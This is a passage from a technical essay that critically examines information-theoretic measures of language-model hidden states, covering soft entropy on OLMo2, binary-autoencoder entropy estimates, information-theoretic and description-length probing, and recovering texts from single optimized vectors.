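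Soft entropy is fast because it needs a single pass through the data. Binning every activation separately, as in the 2017 information-plane experiment, would take far too much memory for a model the size of OLMo2 32B. Clustering the hidden states would require a separate run for each of the model's 64 layers at each of its 150 training checkpoints.

### Information through a code is a lower bound

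To see what the difference in step 6 measures, suppose that we use the softmax probabilities to draw a random symbol C, which is direction i with probability qᵢ. Averaging the probabilities over all positions gives the overall distribution of C, so step 5 computes H(C). Averaging them over the positions of one input token gives the distribution of C for that token, so the weighted average in step 6 is H(C|X). The difference is

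H(C) − H(C|X) = I(X;C).

Conklin and colleagues never draw the symbols, but their formula gives exactly the mutual information that the symbols would share with the input token. Drawing C requires only the hidden state Z and some fresh randomness, so the data processing inequality applies:

I(X;C) ≤ I(X;Z).

The same argument applies to any code computed from the hidden state, random or not. Information measured through a code is therefore a lower bound on the information in the hidden state, apart from sampling error.

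The bound can be loose because, with 100 symbols, I(X;C) cannot exceed log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits per layer, while telling apart 50,000 equally likely tokens takes 15.6 bits. The highest value that Conklin and colleagues report for any fully trained open-weight model is 0.15 on the scale from 0 to 1, or about 1 bit per layer, far below the 6.64-bit ceiling.

The average over tokens in step 6 must be weighted for the result to be a mutual information. *Representations as Language* (Conklin and Smith, 2024) and the 2025 thesis used a plain average instead. Suppose one token fills 99% of positions and always gives the same symbol, while another fills the remaining 1% and gives all 100 symbols equally often. The mutual information is 0.08 bits, but using the plain average gives about −3.2. Conklin and colleagues recomputed their training curves with the plain average and found the same overall pattern.

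H(C) alone does not measure the information in a hidden state either, because it includes the randomness of the code. If every input produced the same hidden state, H(C) would still be positive, and only subtracting that randomness would bring the result to zero. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) reports H(C) without the subtraction for networks that solve optimization problems, where it can measure how widely the hidden states spread over different directions.

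Conklin tested soft entropy on samples from Gaussian distributions with 16 to 256 dimensions, whose differential entropy can be calculated from a formula. After a conversion that uses the width of each bin, the estimates were close to the true values. But doubling a Gaussian's standard deviation raises its differential entropy by 1 bit per dimension without changing its soft entropy, because step 1 removes length. Any agreement on scale must therefore come from the bin widths used in the conversion. The test also provides little evidence about how much mutual information the code preserves.

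### Stretching one coordinate

Dividing by length makes the measure independent of the overall scale of the activations. Since the reference directions are uniformly distributed, rotating the activation space changes the measure only by random variation. But stretching one coordinate more than another changes the angles between hidden states, and so changes their codes.

Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first is 1 or −1 depending on the current token, and the second is 1 or −1 depending on the next token, which the model has worked out from earlier text. All four combinations are equally likely. For simplicity, the code uses ε = 0.25 and four reference directions, which point both ways along each axis. The table shows how many bits of information pass through the code.

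| Coordinates | About the current token | About the next token | Next ÷ current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.48 | 0.48 | 1 |
| Next-token coordinate × 10 | 0.004 | 0.96 | about 230 |
| Current-token coordinate × 10 | 0.96 | 0.004 | about 0.004 |

The exact hidden state holds 1 bit about each token in all three cases, and a later layer could read both tokens by checking two signs. Raising the temperature ε to 1 in the original coordinates also lowers both values, from 0.48 to 0.14 bits.

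Soft entropy therefore has a weaker form of the problem that led Conklin and colleagues to reject differential entropy. The thesis notes that a softmax is not invariant under linear transformations. Conklin and Smith's earlier method divided each neuron's range, from the smallest to the largest activation, into equal bins and averaged the neurons' entropies. They describe it as invariant under linear transformations, but it is invariant only under maps that rescale or shift each neuron separately.

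| Change to the hidden states | Separate bins for each neuron | Soft entropy | Exact mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double every activation | same | same | same |
| Stretch one neuron tenfold | same | can change | same |
| Add a constant vector | same | can change | same |
| Rotate the space | can change | same on average | same |

The code also ignores the length of hidden states. For example, the four hidden states on one line in the discussion of matrix-based entropy hold 2 bits about their inputs, but they point the same way and get the same code, so the measured information is zero. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that the method uses only angles and cite evidence that length in language models mostly reflects how common a word is. Ignoring length is also more reasonable in transformers than in other networks because transformers normalize hidden states between layers.

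### OLMo2's training curves

Conklin and colleagues used soft entropy to revive the theory that networks first fit their data and then compress it. They measured complexity, the information the code carries about the input, and expressivity, the information it carries about the text that follows. Their main example was OLMo2, a family of language models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. The measurements used 10,000 samples of web text.

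In the 7-billion-parameter model, complexity and expressivity both rose early in training. As the model's prediction error levelled off, complexity began to fall while expressivity held steady. The 32-billion-parameter model followed a similar path, but the 1-billion-parameter model oscillated after the initial rise and drifted slowly away from what the researchers consider optimal compression. Pythia 6.9B was still expanding late in training, which they attribute to too little training data. In the thesis, BERT showed no overall compression during 2 million training steps.

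The fall in complexity does not show that the hidden states lost information about the current token, because complexity is a lower bound on the true mutual information and can fall while the true value stays constant. As in the tanh network from 2017, the true mutual information cannot fall as long as different texts produce different hidden states.

The curves do reflect a change in geometry. The table of stretched coordinates suggests that training may enlarge the directions that predict the next token relative to those that identify the current one. This wouldn't mean that the hidden states had lost information about the current token.

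Conklin's companion essay, *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, compares a language model to a JPEG, which discards detail that viewers would not notice. It argues that trillions of words cannot fit into a model's weights, so some must be lost. This claim concerns how much training data the weights store, whereas soft entropy measures what a hidden state holds about the text the model is currently reading. A model could retain little of its training data and still have hidden states that identify every input.

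Conklin and colleagues still found the two phases when they repeated the measurement with 50 directions instead of 100 and with two other datasets. These checks make it unlikely that the pattern depends on the exact number of directions or on one kind of text, but they don't address unequal stretching. To test the effect of stretching, researchers could subtract each layer's average hidden state and rescale the result so that it varies equally in all directions. This would remove the effect of any invertible linear map, apart from a rotation. They could also vary the temperature while keeping the directions fixed.

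### How close is a model to optimal compression?

To summarize a model in one number, Conklin and colleagues define

optimality = I(Y;Z) / I(X;Z),

where Y is the following text and both quantities come from the code. They consider a ratio of 1 optimal, because each bit kept about the input then provides a bit about the output. As training continues, the two larger OLMo2 models move towards 1, and many other open-weight models end up close to it.

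The limit of 1 comes from the data processing inequality. A hidden state computed only from X cannot contain more information about Y than about X. But at the token level, X is only the current token, while the hidden state depends on all the preceding text, so the ratio can exceed 1, as in the second row of the table of stretched coordinates. The limit holds when X is the whole preceding text, but that text is too varied to measure directly.

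A ratio below 1 doesn't prove that a model is wasteful either. Conklin and colleagues note that the true information bottleneck bound can lie below the line where the two quantities are equal. They could compute the bound numerically only for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens, and otherwise used the line.

They also measured the ratio with longer labels made of two, three or four consecutive tokens before and after each position. Longer labels gave ratios closer to 1, which they interpret as more optimal compression of context. But rare labels also bring the ratio closer to 1. If every label occurs only once in the sample, the entropy given a label comes from a single hidden state. The formula then gives the same result for X and Y, so the ratio is exactly 1, even in an untrained network.

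Conklin and colleagues warn that their estimates for four-token labels are noisy for this reason, but report that shorter labels give reliable results. Estimates for three-token labels should still contain some of this bias, because many three-token sequences occur only once even in millions of tokens. Shuffling the labels among the positions would measure the bias.

### Benchmark scores of 47 models

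Conklin and colleagues then compared their measures with the average scores of 47 open-weight models on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. To measure preference information, they took pairs of answers, one preferred by raters and one rejected, and computed how much information the code contains about which kind the model is reading. The table shows each measure's rank correlation with the average benchmark score. The first three measures use single tokens as labels.

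| Measure | Correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| Complexity | −0.38 |
| Expressivity | 0.08 |
| Optimality | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

Optimality did not predict every skill. Its correlation with scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions such as a word limit, was 0.07, statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.63). Preference information had a higher correlation with IFEval scores, at 0.39.

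A number computed in a specified way from the published models tends to be higher for better models, and this holds even if the code misses some of the information in the hidden states. What the correlations mean is less certain. Overall scale can't explain the differences between models, and the calibrated temperature adjusts for dimension, but each model stretches its activation space in its own way. The optimality result might therefore reflect how models arrange their hidden states rather than how much information they discard.

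The preference result has another explanation, which Conklin and colleagues partly acknowledge. Raters often preferred answers that were more relevant or correct. A more capable model can presumably distinguish such answers better, so its hidden states would separate preferred answers from rejected ones more clearly. Preference information would then be as much a result of ability as a cause of it. The 47 models also come from only six families, so they are not independent cases.

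They suggested using optimality to decide when to stop training or which checkpoint to keep, but had not yet tested this. The ratio would suffice for this purpose if it predicted performance better than the ordinary training loss does.

### One-bit codes

Soft entropy uses random directions that do not depend on the model. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, instead train a network to find a good code. It works like a sparse autoencoder, except that each feature is either 0 or 1:

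bᵢ = 1 if wᵢ·z ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

Here wᵢ is a learned direction. By default the code has four times as many bits as the hidden state has activations, so 2,048 activations become 8,192 bits. The cutoff is always zero, so multiplying a hidden state by a positive number doesn't change its code. Like soft entropy, the code depends only on the hidden state's direction.

Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus two penalties. One is on the entropy of the bits, and the other is on the covariance between each pair of bits, to discourage them from varying together. To estimate the entropy of a set of hidden states, Cho and colleagues encode them all, find the fraction xᵢ of codes in which each bit is 1, and add up an entropy for each bit. Their printed formula is

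H = −Σ xᵢ log₂ xᵢ.

The printed formula omits the term for the bit being 0, which has probability 1 − xᵢ. The correct entropy of one bit is −xᵢ log₂ xᵢ − (1 − xᵢ) log₂(1 − xᵢ). The printed formula gives 0.5 bits instead of 1 for a bit that is 1 half the time, and 0.14 instead of 0.47 for a bit that is 1 nine times in ten.

Cho and colleagues tested the method on artificial hidden states with a known entropy. They chose r perpendicular vectors, with r between 0 and 512, and formed each hidden state by tossing a fair coin for every vector and adding up the vectors whose coins came up heads. These states have an entropy of r bits, and the estimates matched it closely. With one code bit for each coin, however, the printed formula would give r/2. The experiments may have used the correct formula, in which case the equation is just a misprint, or the trained code may have used about two bits per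 coin. Without the penalties, the estimates were clearly too high.

### Can 262,144 samples show 700 bits?

Cho and colleagues studied Llama 3.2-1B using 262,144 hidden states for each layer and token position, and reported entropies of up to almost 700 bits. But 262,144 is 2¹⁸, so 18 bits are enough to index every hidden state in the sample. The entropy of the codes actually recorded therefore cannot exceed 18 bits, however long each code is.

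The larger number comes from treating the bits separately. For any set of bits,

H(b₁, …, bₘ) ≤ H(b₁) + … + H(bₘ),

with equality only if all the bits are independent. If they are independent, the sum can correctly describe the distribution behind the sample, even when it is far more than 18 bits. The artificial test works for this reason. Its 65,536 samples need only 16 bits to index, but the coins really were independent, so the estimate of 512 bits was right.

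The penalty on covariance doesn't guarantee independence, because covariance is measured between only two bits at a time. If two bits are fair coin tosses and a third is 1 only when they differ, any two of the three are independent. Every covariance is therefore zero, and the separate entropies add up to 3 bits. But the first two bits determine the third, so the joint entropy is only 2 bits. In the same way, 13 coin tosses can produce 8,191 bits that are independent in pairs, with separate entropies that add up to 8,191 bits and a joint entropy of 13.

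Real hidden states are unlikely to be this extreme, but the sample can't rule out strong dependence among many bits. According to McAllester and Stratos's theorem, no method that is valid for every distribution could guarantee more than about 43 bits from 262,144 samples. An estimate of 700 bits therefore depends on assuming independence.

The sum can also be either higher or lower than the mutual information between the input and the hidden state. With the correct formula, and apart from sampling error, it is an upper bound on the entropy of the code, which is itself a lower bound on that mutual information.

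Cho and colleagues also ran a test on real hidden states by feeding Llama random sequences of r tokens, using only two different tokens, so the hidden states could hold at most r bits. They found the estimates consistent with this limit, but note that the test is weak because nobody knows how much of the sequence a hidden state retains.

### Layer bandwidth and in-context learning

In ordinary text, the estimated entropy of a layer's hidden states rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off. It levelled off later and at higher values in deeper layers. Cho and colleagues conclude that each layer has a fixed bandwidth and discards or distorts information beyond it.

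This is partly true of the code. If its entropy is below 700 bits, it cannot preserve every detail of a 1,024-token text, which generally contains more information than that. The same limit need not apply to the hidden state, because the code loses a good deal of it. In a related test on four layers, reconstructions from the code had average cosine similarities of only 0.68 to 0.82 with the original hidden states. The sum also depends only on how often each bit is 1, so it may plateau because these frequencies settle once the model has read a few dozen tokens, whatever the hidden state retains from earlier text.

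The comparison between layers also depends on the scale of the activations, much as feature counts from sparse autoencoders do. Doubling a layer's activations doubles the reconstruction error but leaves the penalties on the bits unchanged, so training favours a longer effective code. If deeper layers have larger activations, this alone could raise their estimated entropy.

Cho and colleagues studied in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. The task was to classify sentences from film reviews, with zero to eight labelled examples placed before each sentence. They encoded the hidden state of the final token, just before the model answers. More examples generally improved accuracy but lowered the estimated entropy. They conclude that in-context learning works by removing information irrelevant to the task.

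The result suggests that these hidden states become more alike when the prompt contains more examples, which is plausible if the model is preparing one of two answers. It doesn't show that information has disappeared. Adding examples makes the prompts more varied, and as long as different prompts produce different hidden states, the exact mutual information between prompts and hidden states rises. The differences between hidden states may have become too small to justify the extra bits needed to encode them.

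Cho and colleagues also trained a new autoencoder for each number of examples, so the codes differ between conditions. Using one autoencoder for all conditions would make the entropies easier to compare. A more direct test of their explanation would be to train a decoder to recover the words of the film review from the final hidden state, and check whether it does worse as the number of examples grows.

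## Probes for linguistic properties

Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a property from a network's hidden states. They freeze the network, collect its hidden states for many labelled inputs and train the probe to predict the labels. For example, a probe might use the hidden state at the word "love" to predict whether the word is a noun, as in "love is blind", or a verb. Fedzechkina and colleagues describe a probe's accuracy as a proxy for how accessible the information is.

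Probing is a strong argument against relying on invariance alone. Amjad and Geiger's pairs of networks show that two outputs can have the same mutual information even when one is much easier to read than the other.

### A probe's error as a bound on mutual information

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue that the purpose of probing is to estimate the mutual information between a property T, such as a word's part of speech, and the hidden state Z:

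I(T;Z) = H(T) − H(T|Z).

The frequencies of the labels give an estimate of H(T). Computing H(T|Z) would require the true probability of every label given every hidden state, which nobody knows. A probe supplies approximate probabilities q(t|z) instead. Its cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ q(t|z), exceeds H(T|Z) by the average KL divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. That divergence is never negative, so, apart from sampling error,

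I(T;Z) ≥ H(T) − cross-entropy of the probe.

A better probe gives a tighter bound, so Pimentel and colleagues recommended using the best-performing probe, however complex. This contradicted the common advice to keep probes simple so that they don't learn the task themselves.

### Eleven languages and two tasks

They probed a multilingual version of BERT in Basque, Czech, English, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu, Turkish and Urdu. In separate tasks, the probes predicted each word's part of speech and the grammatical relation between two linked words, such as a verb and its subject. For each estimate, they trained 50 neural networks and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data.

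For comparison, they trained probes on two kinds of vectors that identify a word but contain no information about its sentence. fastText vectors were trained earlier on large amounts of text, while one-hot vectors give each word its own coordinate. The table shows how many bits of uncertainty about the part of speech remained in four of the languages.

| Language | Without any vector | With BERT | With fastText | With one-hot |
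|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 |
| Tamil | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.57 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 |

BERT's gain over fastText was positive in five of the eleven languages. The largest gain was 0.27 bits in Korean, about 9% of the entropy of the labels, and the lowest was −0.13 bits in Turkish. For grammatical relations, the gain was positive in every language, from 0.05 bits in Turkish to 0.55 bits, or 12%, in English.

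The negative gains must be estimation errors. If BERT's hidden state identifies the word, it holds at least as much information about the part of speech as any vector computed from the word alone. The probes on BERT did not learn to extract all of it with the available training data.

FastText and one-hot vectors have the same mutual information with the part of speech, as long as different words have different vectors. Yet their estimated values for Tamil differ by 1.1 bits. The Tamil training set had only about 6,300 words, and fastText gives related words similar vectors, which helps a probe generalize to words it has rarely seen.

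### Why mutual information can't rank layers

Pimentel and colleagues also proved a theorem that casts doubt on their own approach. Suppose that no two sentences produce the same hidden states in BERT. The sentence S then determines the hidden states, and the hidden states determine the sentence. The data processing inequality applies in both directions:

I(T;S) ≥ I(T;BERT(S)) ≥ I(T;S).

The hidden states therefore hold exactly as much information about the property as the sentence does. The same is true of any layer that maps different sentences to different states, even in an untrained network. A perfect probe would measure how much information the sentence carries about a word's part of speech, which is a fact about the language rather than about BERT.

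The assumption that nothing is lost now has strong support for transformers that predict the next token. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with smooth activation functions and randomly chosen starting weights, different prompts almost surely give different hidden states at the last token. This holds before training and after any finite number of training steps. In billions of comparisons across six language models, they found no two prompts with the same hidden state. The proof doesn't cover bidirectional models such as BERT, and storing numbers at low precision can create exceptions.

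In such a model, the layers' hidden states at all positions are invertible functions of one another on the prompts. The mutual information between a property of the prompt and these hidden states is therefore the same for every layer. Any other measure that is unaffected by all invertible maps also fails to distinguish the layers.

### Usable information

To measure accessibility, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, restricted the predictors that may read the data. Let V be a family of predictors, such as all linear classifiers. The uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who can use only this family is

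H_V(Y|Z) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f(y|z)],

the lowest cross-entropy that predictors in the family can reach or approach. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that ignore Z. The usable information, also called V-information, is

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z).

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, usable information can depend on which variable predicts the other, so the notation includes an arrow.

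Xu and colleagues illustrate usable information with encrypted messages. An intercepted message can have high mutual information with an opponent's plans, but a reader who can't break the code can use almost none of it. Decryption makes the information usable without adding any. The data processing inequality therefore does not hold for usable information, which can rise from one layer of a network to the next.

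One experiment used videos of digits moving in a completely predictable way. Every pair of frames had the same mutual information, so mutual information couldn't be used to recover their order. Usable information, with an image-predicting neural network as the predictive family, recovered the order of frames fewer than nine steps apart.

Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues proved that, for bounded data and linear predictors with bounded weights, the estimation error shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of samples. McAllester and Stratos's theorem shows that large values of mutual information are much harder to guarantee without restricting the distribution.

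*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls usable information "observer-relative" and describes a version for single examples. This version compares the probabilities that the best predictors with and without access to the input assign to the correct label. It is negative when the predictor would have done better by ignoring the input.

### What a linear probe can undo

A linear probe maps a hidden state z to scores Wz + b, one for each label, and converts the scores into probabilities. If the hidden states change to z′ = Az + c, where A is an invertible matrix, a probe with weights WA⁻¹ and bias b − WA⁻¹c makes the same predictions as before. Invertible affine maps therefore leave linear usable information unchanged, though a nonlinear invertible map can change it. Invertible affine maps include rescaling each neuron separately, rotating the space, stretching any direction and adding a constant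 vector.

This result requires an unregularized probe. If training penalizes the squared weights, doubling the activations halves the weights the probe needs and quarters the penalty, so the best probe changes. If the bias is not penalized, rotating or shifting the activations still makes no difference, but stretching them by different amounts in different directions does. *LUMOS* (2026), which probes language models for whether an answer is correct, standardizes the activations before fitting a logistic regression. This removes the effect of each neuron's scale even if the probe is regularized, but not the effect of maps that mix neurons.

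Usable information can also depend on the units of the property. Xu and colleagues show that if Y is a number and the probe makes Gaussian predictions with a fixed variance of 1/2, linear usable information in nats is R² times the variance of Y, where R² is the share of the variance that linear regression explains. Doubling Y quadruples this usable information but leaves R² unchanged.

A small example shows how much a nonlinear map can matter. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent signs, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and let the probe predict their product. The signs determine the product, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Now change the coordinates to

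u = x₁ + x₂,  v = x₁ − x₂ + u².

| x₁ | x₂ | Product | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 4 |

In the original coordinates, a linear probe gains 0 bits. Let y = x₁x₂, and let s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b be the probe's score for y = 1. The probe's cross-entropy is the average of log₂(1 + e^(−ys)) over the four cases. The average of ys is zero for any weights. Since the function is convex in ys, its average is at least its value at zero, which is 1 bit. The probe therefore can't do better than giving each answer a probability of 1/2.

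The map is invertible because u is the sum of the signs and v − u² is their difference. In the new coordinates, the threshold v = 3 separates the two classes. The cross-entropy of a probe with score k(v − 3) approaches zero as k increases, so the linear usable information is 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit in both coordinate systems.

Accuracy can give a different impression from usable information. In the original coordinates, the linear usable information is zero, but a classifier that answers 1 only when both signs are positive is right in three cases out of four.

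Something similar happens in Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares two linear probes that read the board from the model's hidden states. A probe for whether each square was black, white or empty was 74% accurate, while a probe for whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent was 99% accurate. A disc's colour is the product of two signs, one for whose disc it is and one for which colour moves next. A linear probe can read each sign easily without being able to read their product easily.

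### Description length

A probe can reach high accuracy by memorizing each word's label. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced a control task in 2019 that assigns each word a random part of speech, the same one in every sentence. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, applied this task to the language model ELMo. In its lowest layer, which represents words without their context, a probe predicted the random labels more accurately than the real ones.

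They proposed measuring description length instead. This is the number of bits needed to send all the labels to someone who has the hidden states but not the trained probe. Their online code works as follows:

1. Send the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, at a cost of log₂ K bits each for K possible labels.
2. Have the sender and the receiver train identical probes on the labels sent so far.
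3. Send the next block of labels using the probe's predictions. Each label costs −log₂ of the probability the probe gave it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, roughly doubling the total number of labels sent each time, until none remain.

The code is short if the probe learns to make good predictions from few examples. A second method, which explicitly includes the bits needed to send the probe's weights, gave similar results. The table shows the online code for about 950,000 words.

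| ELMo layer | Accuracy on real / random labels | Description length in kilobits, real / random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

In layer 0, the random labels took almost twice as many bits as the real ones, even though the probe predicted them more accurately. Layers 1 and 2 had nearly the same accuracy, and their order changed with the random seed. Layer 1 consistently had the shorter description length, at about 0.1 bits per word. When Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings on layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight of them, but description length was always shorter for the real ones.

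Description length also distinguished a trained ELMo from one whose weights above the lowest layer were random. For grammatical relations, the first layer above the lowest gave 94.0% accuracy and a description length of 74 kilobits in the trained network, compared with 90.3% and 106 kilobits in the random one. If both networks keep all sentences distinct, their representations have the same mutual information with the labels, so training has only made the labels easier to learn from the representations.

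On average, the description length can be shorter than H(T) by at most the mutual information. Unlike mutual information, it can change when the activations are rescaled, because how quickly a probe learns depends on its starting weights and learning rate.

### Is the choice of probe arbitrary?

A result that depends on the family of predictors can seem to reflect the researcher's choice of family rather than the network. Xu and colleagues trained representations to hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from one family of neural networks, and found that other families could often still extract it. Researchers who choose the family after seeing the results could therefore make a representation appear either to hide the attribute or to reveal it.

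General criteria for a good probe don't fully resolve this. Hewitt and Liang recommended choosing probes by selectivity, the difference in accuracy between the real task and the control task, while Pimentel and colleagues used the information gain over a baseline. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) found that the two criteria are equivalent apart from irrelevant terms and led to very similar choices in practice. Neither criterion specifies who or what is supposed to use the information.

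*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) proposes a better way to choose the probe family, by giving the probe the same form as the part of the model that receives the hidden states. The paper applies this to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different words. Its probe has the same structure as an attention head, but its weights are newly trained to reconstruct the sentence's syntax tree, which records which word depends on which.

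They estimated that English sentences contain an average of 31.2 bits of information about their syntax trees. The probe could extract up to 28.0 bits from BERT, and up to 27.7 and 25.5 from the related models ALBERT and RoBERTa. It extracted the most from middle or slightly later layers, although the mutual information was the same in every layer. A more restricted probe, like those in earlier work, recovered only 23 bits. The probe could not do the same with an untrained transformer.

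Such a probe can adjust its weights to undo any invertible linear map of the hidden states, but it has no bias to undo a shift. Its result shows what an attention head could extract, not what BERT's heads do extract. When the trees were built from BERT's own attention weights, no head produced trees that closely resembled the correct ones.

The same principle applies when something outside the model reads its hidden states. If a safety monitor is a linear classifier, linear usable information measures how much it could learn from them. For the privacy risk that Fedzechkina and colleagues studied, the probe family should include whatever an attacker could train, so a low score from a linear probe would be weak evidence of privacy.

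### Language models in 2026

A linear probe's score can rise because information already present has become easier to decode linearly, though recent studies of language models often interpret a higher score as the appearance of information. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) trained linear probes to predict numerical scores in a prompt from the hidden states at the score tokens. R² was low in early layers and rose above 0.85 in late ones. The token at each position is itself the score, so its identity should be available from the start. The later layers probably convert it into a form that makes its numerical value linearly decodable.

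A falling probe score is similarly ambiguous. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes linear probes that separate true statements from false ones in early to middle layers but not in later ones. It notes that the information may have been lost or may no longer be linearly separable. If the model keeps all prompts distinct, only the second explanation is possible for the exact hidden states at all positions.

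High accuracy can also come from the probe itself. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) bounds how much a small probe can memorize. If N yes-or-no labels are random and the probe's weights hold P bits, its accuracy on the training data can exceed chance by at most an amount proportional to √(P/N). For 10,000 bits of weights and a million labels, the limit is about 6 percentage points. Higher accuracy therefore rules out pure memorization, but it doesn't show that the model computed the property, because the labels might follow a simple rule that the probe can apply to the words of the input.

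Garg tests for this by comparing each probe with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the best score possible from a chosen set of simple inputs, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. The result is

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Neither the floor nor the ceiling depends on the coordinates of the hidden states, so the result is invariant under the same maps as the probe score. For other researchers' published probes, Garg estimated the floor from features of the text and set the ceiling to its maximum of 1, which can only lower the result.

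One published claim is that Llama-2 represents the geographical coordinates of places. Predicting coordinates from short letter sequences in place names gave an R² of 0.61 for places around the world, but the published probes recovered 63–77% of the remaining range for world and US places. For locations in New York City, the letter sequences gave an R² of 0.33 and the probes scored 0.22 and 0.36, so the probes showed little beyond what can be predicted from the names.

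Probes for truth also gave mixed results. On statements comparing two numbers, the wording alone predicted the truth with 97–99% accuracy. But when Garg trained on these statements and tested on Spanish–English translations, predictions from the wording were no better than chance, while the published probes reached 97%. The text alone also predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status about as well as probes of a chatbot's hidden states did. The conversations had been written to reveal these attributes, so this comparison can't show whether the model represents them.

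Garg also shows that a lower probe score does not necessarily mean a worse hidden state. Small transformers learned to combine the results of several simulated studies, and a probe predicted the studies' total precision from the hidden states. On a different kind of data, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the new data contained less information about the precision, so the ceiling on R² also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe recovered 78% of the available range on the original data and 82% on the new data.

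## How much text fits in one vector

Probes predict labels that a researcher chose in advance. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) instead tried to recover an entire text, token by token, from a single vector. They decoded the vector with an ordinary language model whose weights were frozen, and measured how much the vector reduced the model's cross-entropy on the text. The method therefore needs no probability density over activations.

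### Searching for the vector

Kuratov and colleagues placed one extra vector, the size of a token's embedding, in front of a text and searched for values that make the model reproduce the text:

1. Give the vector random starting values.
2. Have the model predict each token from the vector and the correct tokens before it.
3. Add up −log₂ of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens. The sum is the text's total cross-entropy in bits.
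4. Adjust the vector to lower this sum, and repeat from step 2 up to 5,000 times or until the model's first choice is correct at every position.

Every text gets its own vector. The information gain is

C = H_LM − H_LM+vector,

the total cross-entropy without the vector minus the total with it. If a model needs 2,500 bits to encode a passage by itself and 400 with the vector, the gain is 2,100 bits.

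The texts were passages from old books, fan fiction published after October 2024 (too late for the models to have trained on it), and words drawn at random from a list of 100,000. The table gives the longest book passage that each model reproduced with 99% accuracy, and the average gain in bits.

| Model | Longest book passage | Gain, books | Gain, fan fiction | Gain, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
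| Pythia-160M | 80 tokens | 396 | 378 | 501 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 tokens | 793 | 777 | 1,108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 tokens | 2,120 | 2,214 | 2,265 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 tokens | 4,866 | 4,769 | 4,541 |

Llama-3.1-8B reproduced at most 792 tokens of random words from one vector, about half as many as for books, but the vector supplied nearly the same number of bits in both cases. The model can predict much of a book by itself, so the vector has to supply only the rest. For texts too long to reproduce, the vector still reduced the model's uncertainty about the text by a roughly constant number of bits. The limit grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors.

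### Why most of the storage goes unused

The vector for Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 16-bit numbers, which take 32,768 bits to store. A gain of 2,120 bits is about 6.5% of that. For Llama-3.1-8B, the original text takes up only about 0.8 times as much disk space as the vector that reproduces it, so storing the vector instead saves no space.

One reason is that many vectors reproduce the same text. When Kuratov and colleagues repeated the search from different starting values, the vectors for one text were often no more alike than vectors for different texts. The bits that distinguish these vectors carry no information about the text.

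The amount of storage doesn't determine the gain either. Pythia-1.4B, OPT-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B all use vectors of 2,048 numbers, but their gains on books were 793, 713 and 2,120 bits.

### Changing the vector's coordinates

If we replace every vector m with g(m), where g is an invertible map, and have the model apply the inverse of g first, the model recovers m and gives every token the same probability as before. The gain therefore stays the same, although the differential entropy of the vectors can change. Without the inverse step, the frozen model receives a different vector and the gain can disappear. The gain is thus a kind of usable information, with a single frozen decoder as the only permitted predictor.

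The search for the vector does depend on coordinates, because gradient descent takes a different path in each coordinate system. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) wrote the vector as Wz + b and adjusted the matrix W, the vector b and the 256 numbers in z together. Since b alone can take any value, this search can reach every vector that a direct search can, so the best possible gain is the same. But for the language model SmolLM2-1.7B, the average gain rose from 1,208 bits with the direct search to 3,271 bits with this one. A better search may therefore find a larger gain than the one measured.

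### Is the gain mutual information?

Let T be a text drawn at random from some source, and M the vector found for it. As with probes, the model's cross-entropy exceeds the true entropy, so the average gain is

C = I(T;M) + (excess without the vector) − (excess with the vector).

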